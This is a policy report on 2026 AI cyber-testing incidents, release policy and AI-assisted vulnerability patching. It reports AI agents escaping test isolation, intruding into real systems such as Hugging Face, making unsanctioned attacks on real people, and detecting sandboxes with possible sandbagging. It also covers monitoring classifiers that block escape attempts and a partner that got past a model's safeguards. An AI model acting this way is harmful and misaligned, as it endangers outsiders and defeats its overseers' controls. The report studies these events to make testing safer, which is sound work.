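When several developers hire the same testing contractor, one mistake can affect them all. The security company Irregular ran the tests behind Anthropic's incidents. It also told OpenAI about a test in which the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real web address, and the model broke into the real site. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same problem in one test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

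| Test | How agents reached the internet | Known effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | AISI allowed it | Attempts to deceive real people; no lasting harm found |
| OpenAI, internal | Agents broke out of isolation | Intrusion into Hugging Face; private code copied |
| Anthropic, run by Irregular | Set-up mistake | Access to outside organisations' systems; harmful package on 15 machines |
| OpenAI, run by Irregular | Set-up mistake | Intrusion into one real website |

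In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics and reached non-public files, but no confidential patient data. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that this happened during OpenAI's "research activities", which may not have been a test of hacking ability. Rules that cover only security testing could therefore miss similar cases.

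### A procedure for safer tests

After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced that it had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, with support from the NCSC (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Official guidance published that autumn adds practical detail. Three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued ten voluntary practices, which The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarises. Australia's signals intelligence agency published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). Together with the changes at AISI and Anthropic, they suggest the following procedure:

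1. Keep the agent offline by default. Anyone who wants a connection has to justify it. If the test needs one, allow only listed destinations, through a gateway that staff monitor. Give the agent few permissions and login details that expire quickly.
2. Check the task. Confirm that the agent can solve it by the intended route and that no fictional target shares a name with a real one. Anthropic now requires its outside testers to have the model look for flaws in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.
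3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable before the run. Staff work out how the agent could misuse each tool and connection, on the assumption that it will find any mistake in the set-up. A named senior person then approves the run or refuses it. Approval for an earlier model shouldn't carry over to a stronger one, because AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement soon enough.
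4. Watch the run live. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts an agent's actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. It blocks an attempt to escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.
5. Give staff the power to stop the run, and practise using it. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from one weekend, or roughly 350 an hour, so even AISI's one-hour response would leave an agent time for hundreds of actions.
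6. Record the exact set-up of every run. If someone later discovers a mistake, the tester can then look up which runs it affected. Anthropic had to search for them, and missed some.

AISI called its changes a first phase and resumed "most" of its evaluation activity. The tests still on hold were presumably among the highest-risk cyber evaluations, since those were the ones it had paused. By mid-November it was running Zero Energy, so at least some very demanding cyber tests had restarted.

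When AISI disclosed the incident, it was still agreeing the scope of an independent review with METR and checking old tests for similar behaviour. It had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by then, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Whether the scan covered every test with internet access matters more than the number of transcripts, as Anthropic's missed incident shows.

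### What isolation costs

Isolating a test from the internet protects outsiders, but it makes the test less realistic, so the results may understate what a model can do. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet. Irregular is not neutral, since it sells such tests and its own set-up failed, but the argument is sound for tasks such as researching a target from public information.

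An artificial environment can also change how an agent behaves. In an experiment that AISI reported in April, an agent worked out that it was inside a test sandbox. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly and so look safer than it is. A model might also act more dangerously if it believes everything is simulated. In July, that belief served as an excuse for attacking real people.

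The evidence so far favours testing offline by default. The two Astra models solved Zero Energy offline, so isolation didn't hide a very serious ability. AISI also used simulations, which put no real maintainer at risk, to discover GPT-6 Astra's tendency to make unsanctioned attacks. Evaluators can give an agent offline copies of the documentation and software it is likely to need, and have consenting people play the outsiders.

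AISI could measure how much using the offline copy still lowers a model's success rate by testing the same model on the same range, both with the offline copy and with tightly filtered internet access. If the success rates were close, AISI would have little reason to accept the extra risk of internet access. If they differed greatly, it would at least know how far its offline results understate a model's ability.

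Isolation can also fail. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to keep them offline, and that the company concluded isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. Even an offline test therefore needs live monitoring and a practised shutdown.

Stopping the tests altogether would protect outsiders from test accidents, but it would also use up lead time. AISI's pause lasted about two months, a large share of a four-to-seven-month lead.

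### What a public tester owes to outsiders

The people AISI's agents targeted had not given permission, as a system's owner does before a red team attacks it. Some were probably outside the UK, where they have no say over a British agency. AISI should therefore do more than try to avoid accidents. It should quickly tell these people that they were targeted, help them check and clean their systems, and pay reasonable costs.

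Victims need to be told promptly because they may not discover an intrusion themselves. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic notified them three days after identifying the incidents. An executive at the security company Mitiga writes in a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there. He objects that the American practices are written for the organisations that run the agents and neglect those the agents harm.

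AISI did fairly well by this standard. It published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and had already notified GitHub, which hosts the open-source project. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had dealt with. It also contacted other affected parties and shared its investigation with Anthropic and OpenAI.

A sensible rule would have the tester first notify the people affected and any platform that can shut down the agent's accounts. The tester should tell the cyber agencies of its own country and the victim's country the same day, since the agent may have reached others. It should tell the model's developer soon afterwards so that the developer can warn other testers. The tester can wait a few days to publish an account while victims secure their systems, but it should not wait until it has finished a long investigation.

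Testers should also report near misses. The American practices define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A log of only actual damage would have omitted most of what AISI learned in July. An outside body should investigate serious cases, because a public tester has its own reputation to protect.

British ministers had not settled these questions by October. That month Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including support for those affected, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. A public contact point for anyone who suspects that a test has reached them would be a useful addition. With this and a live record of the accounts its agents created, AISI could have told Demir who he was arguing with.

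## Deciding who gets strong models first

Once safe testing has shown that a model can break into hardened networks, somebody has to decide who may use it. A network's owner could use the same model to find and fix its weak points. Attackers and defenders ask a model for much the same things, so a developer can't release only the defensive capabilities. But developers and governments can control the order in which people get the model, at least for some months. The argument for putting defenders first is that they have more to do. An attacker needs one exploitable flaw, while a software maker has to write a patch and thousands of users have to install it.

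### Four ways to release a strong model

General release with safeguards reaches the most defenders, including small firms and hospitals that would never appear on a list of trusted partners. But safeguards screen requests mainly by their content, and a defender who wants to know whether a flaw is serious may ask for the same working attack as a criminal. In that case, the safeguards will either block both requests or allow both, depending on how strict they are.

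A developer can release a strong model to vetted defenders first, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave its Project Glasswing partners access to Mythos Preview. The partners get a head start, and the developer can watch how a known group uses the model. Everyone else has to wait for the partners' patches, and each additional partner gives attackers another place to steal access from.

Giving a government access to a model before release lets officials evaluate it, secure the state's own systems, and influence when other people get it. Intelligence agencies have a further conflict of interest, because they will soon be unable to spy using any flaw they report to the software's maker.

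Finally, a developer can withhold the model. Outsiders then can't misuse it unless they steal it, but outside defenders get no benefit from it, and the protection lasts only until a rival releases something similar. An unreleased model can also do harm during testing, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The United States combines government access, vetted release and general release in that order. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to set up this process:

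1. Security agencies build a classified set of benchmarks for models' cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, decides whether a particular model qualifies. The director first consults other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.
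3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", which it has chosen together with the government. The stated aims include better security for critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days end when a model is released to trusted partners, though CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes them only as time before release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait well over a month. An earlier draft had 90 days of government access, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. CBS News reports that Trump called off signing the first version because he didn't want to slow innovation.

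The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model, although the label determines which models the government asks to see. Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models on them, but this is a weaker reason to hide the threshold. The government could say in general terms that it covers, for example, models able to take over a hardened network unaided, without revealing the tasks.

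Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to the legal commentary site Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order invokes none. But the clause applies only to that section, and ten days later the government used a different law.

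### The June shutdown of Anthropic's models

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and the publicly available Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, some in the middle of a task.

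The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws. It said the government already knew about them and other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, said officials were also worried that Chinese or Russian military intelligence services might use the models.

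The public evidence doesn't show who was right. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, attackers lost little from the shutdown, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. If Sacks was right, a short withdrawal was defensible, though it also took the models away from defenders. A government tester could have tried the same requests on both models and published a summary of the results within days.

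The legal basis is uncertain too. Commerce probably relied on export regulations, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The regulations let it impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also describes the regulations as a poor fit.

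On 26 June the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved partners and to its own foreign employees. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Users abroad regained access the next day, with tighter safeguards, after a 19-day shutdown.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July.

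At the end of July, officials completed the voluntary framework that the order called for, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, The Next Web reported. Officials briefed selected companies on the framework but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, companies have to keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict which employees can use it and log everyone who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the reviewed model more like the one the public will get but leaves less time to fix a serious problem.

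The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies for the details. A White House spokesperson responded that the details being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

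The government withheld the records but had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling developers which partners could have a covered model before its release. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, about one every three days on average, so the government was already approving partners more than a month before it finished the framework.

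Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that, because of the secrecy, companies that officials have not briefed may not volunteer, since they don't know what they would be agreeing to. A Semafor columnist offers a milder interpretation, suggesting that the government has not yet worked out much that it could hide. The framework's seven-page length fits that reading, though the classified benchmarks may be far more detailed.

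In June, officials also told CAISI, the government's AI-testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI still published results on Kimi K3 in July, so the halt was either brief or incomplete.

### How developers and officials choose the first users

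Developers staged the release of several strong models in 2026, in different ways:

| Model | First users | Wider access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | About 50 companies, plus AISI for testing | Anthropic kept it from the public |
| GPT-5.6, June | A small group of partners known to the government | After about two weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | A limited set of organisations | All paying users within days |
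| Claude Mythos 5.1, by September | "A set of U.S. organizations" | None outside the United States that month |

The criteria for these choices are mostly secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that nobody has published how officials chose the organisations they approved during the summer. According to the list of withheld records, the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted to the national cyber director. A hospital that is not already a developer's customer may therefore never be considered. Yet the June order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

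The only clear criterion in the table is nationality, which is used for Mythos 5.1, and it is a poor one for defence. British and American hospitals run much of the same software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it can use the flaw against both.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend schemes that keep access open for national cyber agencies, incident responders and operators of critical infrastructure in allied countries, even when a government restricts everyone else. Their list is sensible but omits software makers, who should probably come first because one patch to a widely used program can protect millions of users. An operator can benefit from early access if it has permission to test its systems, staff who can act on the findings and accounts secure enough to keep a thief from using the model. A small hospital will often lack the staff and secure accounts, so it may gain more from having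 a vetted security company test its systems.

The government could publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners without naming the partners, which it says would expose confidential business information and endanger national security. Applicants could then see why they had failed and correct the problem, and officials would find it harder to favour their friends. The Center for American Progress warns that under the present secrecy a president could approve the Republican Party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic one. Nobody has reported such a case, but outsiders would have no way of finding out.

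### Whether this is licensing in practice

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". He develops the argument in his article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where he works. The government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who may have it early and approves its public release date. In his view, these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one does. Other companies also saw from the shutdown of Anthropic's models what might happen to them if they refused.

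Some conservatives and libertarians agree. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation who had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order saw the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. In October, the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reported a more explicit threat. Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

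Companies take part by choice under the administration's order, which explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the process as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks. On 29 September six AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that commits them to audits and outside evaluations. Trump called this approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). OpenAI, at least, seems content with the reviews; its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's review of Astra "productive", CBS News reported.

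"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of what happened in June and July. A licensing system requires companies to ask permission and punishes those that act without it. No published rule requires developers to ask, but within two weeks in June the government forced one company to withdraw its models and persuaded another to limit a launch. After those events and Michael's statement, a developer has good reason to treat a government request as an order.

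It is harder to say whether the description still fits. The quick general release of GPT-6 Astra suggests that the government is intervening less. But neither the companies nor the government have to disclose a review or its results, so outsiders would not see a delay that happened before the announcement. Conner's case would be weaker if a developer released a covered model against the government's wishes and faced no penalty.

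Conner, one of the critics, accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he wants Congress to create a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Days before the shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that an outside assessment found unacceptably risky. In an emergency, a statute could let officials act on the same day, provided that they publish their reasons soon afterwards and a judge can overturn the decision.

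### How Britain gets access

AISI gets models early through voluntary agreements with developers. This worked well in April 2026. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to the News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

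In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quoted an official as saying the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, the second model it had declined to submit in a month. AISI's loss of access was only partial, because it had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

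The American government then reversed its policy. On 12 October Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before the model's release in November, which suggests that access to OpenAI's models, at least, had lasted for a month.

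Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that his announcement contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Within days, however, ministers tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. A developer could fall under the clause if, for example, an energy company or data centre relied on its model, as Smith explains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

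The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to go further. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, still lists the lack of a legal power to obtain models among ten gaps in British AI safety, and calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. A new regulator, separate from AISI, would be able to delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

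Such laws would help if a developer wanted to sell in Britain without submitting its model for testing. They would have done little in September, when the developers' own government asked them to hold the models back. If a British demand conflicted with an American export order, a developer would almost certainly obey the American order, since most of its staff and computers are in the United States. It could also keep a model out of Britain altogether, in which case a law covering suppliers to British infrastructure might not apply to it.

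Smith fears that regulation will delay British access further. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The higher European figure fits her argument, because the EU regulates AI more heavily, but the percentages don't show how many delays regulation caused. They also don't show whether the delays affected the strongest models, which matters more for security testing.

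### Countries without a frontier developer

Britain has a well-funded testing institute and close ties to Washington. Most countries have neither, and Singapore's government had no direct access to Mythos in May. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and all others "dependent states". The two producers control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models.

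Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this dependence is worse than relying on an ordinary foreign supplier. A government can cut off access within days, faster than any customer can buy a replacement. It can also restore access selectively and ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States. Attackers keep using downloaded models and accounts obtained under false names, so a restriction may cut off only the defenders.

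A dependent state can't solve this by training its own frontier model. Projections cited in the paper put the cost at $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, and the next generation would cost more. The paper treats even Britain as dependent, because its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts of power and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Domestic computers that can run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure cost far less, from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Independent testing and trained staff would cost tens of millions a year.

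Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, keep an open-weight model in reserve, and regularly practise switching to it. They also recommend that governments negotiate for published criteria, advance notice and exemptions for allies.

These measures protect against different events. Exemptions for allies might not have prevented the June shutdown, which cut off American users too because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart. A second American supplier would have been enough in June, since GPT-5.5 stayed available. It would not have helped in September, when the White House made the same request of both companies. A diplomatic agreement might have helped then, and eventually one did.

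A government that keeps an open-weight model in reserve also needs the hardware to run it. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, and these have to be ready before the government loses access to other models. The government should store its own copy of the model as well, because a hosting service might have to remove Chinese open-weight models if the United States restricts them. In July there were reports that American officials were considering such restrictions.

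Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from one episode, which might be an aberration. They replied in August that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works. The September request and Michael's threat support that claim, although neither led to another shutdown. The danger is also easy to overrate for cyber defence, since the paper itself argues that a country with little money gains more from fixing basic weaknesses than from training a model.

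### Whether open-weight models make staged access pointless

The American framework explicitly exempts open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the policy consultant Joseph Hoefer said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese models. If open models catch up with closed ones after four to seven months, critics can reasonably ask what a government gains by deciding who gets strong models first.

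Giving defenders strong models first gains them time, and some of what they do with that time lasts. Once a software maker fixes a flaw, it stays fixed in every updated copy, even after attackers get a model that could have found it. Staged release may also lengthen the defenders' lead if open-weight developers catch up partly by training on a closed model's answers, because they can't start that training until they can use the model. It makes no difference to developers who catch up through their own research.

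However, staging alone has given only a short lead, about two weeks for GPT-5.6 and days for GPT-6 Astra. For most of the lead time, the closed model is already on general sale, and its safeguards and the developer's ability to close accounts hold attackers back. A government that focuses on the list of trusted partners and neglects these protections is addressing the smaller part of the problem.

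The objection is strongest for systems that nobody can patch. A hospital with early access can learn that its old scanner software has a serious flaw, but the flaw will still be there when an open-weight model can exploit it. In the months before then, the hospital can only isolate the scanner from the rest of its network or replace it.

Open models also catch up faster on some abilities than on others, which is a reason to decide access separately for each ability rather than for a model as a whole. After Kimi K3 was released, restricting help with attacks on weakly defended networks would have achieved little, but restricting help with the most serious browser exploits still kept that help from attackers who relied on open models. A developer could therefore make help with finding flaws widely available early and reserve help with writing working exploits for vetted users.

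Governments can keep some control over open models if they apply export controls at the right points, Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The largest open models need so much hardware that most users will rent it from cloud companies, which can check customers' identities and log what they do. A foreign intelligence service with its own data centre can avoid these checks, but a small criminal group may struggle to.

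A restriction on who can use a model should end when it no longer keeps an ability from attackers. After that it only handicaps defenders who obey the rules, and a small utility may face criminals with a better model than its own. AISI and CAISI already compare new open-weight models with closed ones in their tests. If an open model matched a restricted one at writing exploits, governments could then let any identified defender use the restricted model, unless the developer showed a specific reason to wait.

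## Finding and fixing vulnerabilities across a country

Early access to a strong model protects a country only if defenders use it to repair software before attackers catch up. In 2026, AI models made finding flaws fast and cheap. But the rest of the work still depends heavily on people, who have to confirm each flaw, write a patch and install it on every machine that needs it.

### From discovery to installation

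WolfSSL is a free library of encryption code that runs on billions of devices. It checks certificates, the digital documents that prove who runs a website. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL and wrote an exploit that forged certificates. An attacker could have used it to put up a fake bank website that looked genuine, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May.

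Such a flaw has to pass through six steps before users are safe:

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searching a large program | Choosing which code to search |
| Validation | Writing an exploit that proves the flaw is real | Experts reproduce the flaw |
| Ranking | Suggesting how severe the flaw is | Working out how people use the software |
| Disclosure | Drafting a private report | Waiting for the maintainers, the people who look after the program, to answer |
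| Patch | Drafting a fix | Testing that the fix breaks nothing |
| Installation | Finding machines that lack the patch | Planned downtime, old equipment and owners who don't know they have the software |

WolfSSL's maintainers had released a patch by late May. But every company that builds wolfSSL into a product has to add the patch to its own software, and every owner of the product then has to install the update. A web browser can update itself within days, while a factory controller may go years before its next maintenance or never get the patch.

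Anthropic wrote in May that severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The average presumably leaves out the unpatched flaws, which had no repair time to count, so it makes repair look faster than it is.

### How a backlog builds

Faster discovery can overwhelm maintainers. Suppose the maintainers of a large program receive 25 valid reports a week and can repair 30 flaws, so they keep up. If an AI model then doubles the reports to 50 a week, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After a year, it holds 1,040 flaws (20 × 52), and a new report at the back of the queue waits about 35 weeks (1,040 ÷ 30). Raising repairs to 50 a week at that point would stop the backlog from growing but would not shrink it.

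Maintainers can limit the danger by repairing the most serious flaws first, but only if they can tell which ones those are. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Claude put 91.5% of flaws in the two highest severity categories, while maintainers put 51.3% of the same flaws there. In the example, the maintainers' ratings would produce about 26 serious flaws a week, fewer than the 30 they can repair. Claude's ratings would produce about 46, so the queue of flaws rated serious would grow by 16 a week, and the worst flaws would wait among the others. When the ratings differ, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainers', according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*.

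The backlog could eventually clear, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and developers can use the same models to check new code before they release it. But AI also writes more of that new code, and some experts warn that over 10% of its work introduces new vulnerabilities, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the American think tank CSIS.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

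DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had been trying for a decade to automate finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, programs attacked one another and defended themselves without human help. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams combined language models with older tools for analysing software.

Seven teams reached the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Their systems searched open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million.

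General-purpose models surpassed these results within a year. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The contest's repair rate still looks high, at about 80% of the planted flaws that the systems found, but the systems didn't have to persuade volunteer maintainers to accept patches or install them on computers in places like hospitals.

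### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to use Mythos Preview on important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic committed $100 million in credits for using the model, which mainly pay for searching for vulnerabilities, and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. SecurityWeek reported that in August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers.

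Some of the first flaws found had escaped people and automated tools for years. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own search of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches so far, or about one for every 14 vulnerabilities. One patch can fix several vulnerabilities, so the share fixed may be higher.

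The partners' figures come from a survey that only 33 organisations answered. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. This estimate may be too high if the most active organisations were the ones that answered, and outsiders cannot check it.

### How many open-source flaws maintainers have fixed

The open-source figures are easier to examine. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for each stage, most recently for 2 November:

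| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, so some of them may be wrong. The other 1,862 came from the confirmed group, which left more than 4,000 confirmed findings still unreported. About 28,000 other candidates were still unreviewed and unreported.

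Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% on 22 May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 97 of 1,596 as patched. Yet the backlog tripled over the same period, from about 1,500 unpatched reports to about 4,460, because Anthropic sent roughly 149 reports a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no further reports arrived. The real wait is probably shorter, because Anthropic misses some unannounced patches and some reports will turn out to be mistakes or duplicates.

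*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger and calls the result "a staggering failure". Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 candidates, as VulnCheck does, is unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The difference between 217 and 629 is a legitimate complaint, though, because Anthropic publishes both figures without reconciling them. VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic. An entry doesn't prove that a patch exists, but the number suggests that the ledger is incomplete. Even by the higher count, seven of every eight reported flaws remain unpatched.

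VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the figure is ambiguous, because defenders report flaws privately so that they can fix them before attackers learn of them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*) objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The ledger partly addresses the concern about trust. For each finding, it lists a hash, a short code computed from the finding's description. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. This shows that Anthropic didn't invent the finding afterwards, but not that the flaw was serious.

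Organisations repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. A company can order its staff to install a fix, whereas an open-source project may depend on a few volunteers. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, a pace Anthropic attributes mainly to companies fixing code they own. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

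### Unchecked reports and shorter deadlines

Anthropic could send more reports if it stopped having people check them first. Its free OSS Scanner, launched in October, repeatedly searches the code of open-source projects that apply to use it and sends the findings to the maintainers without this check.

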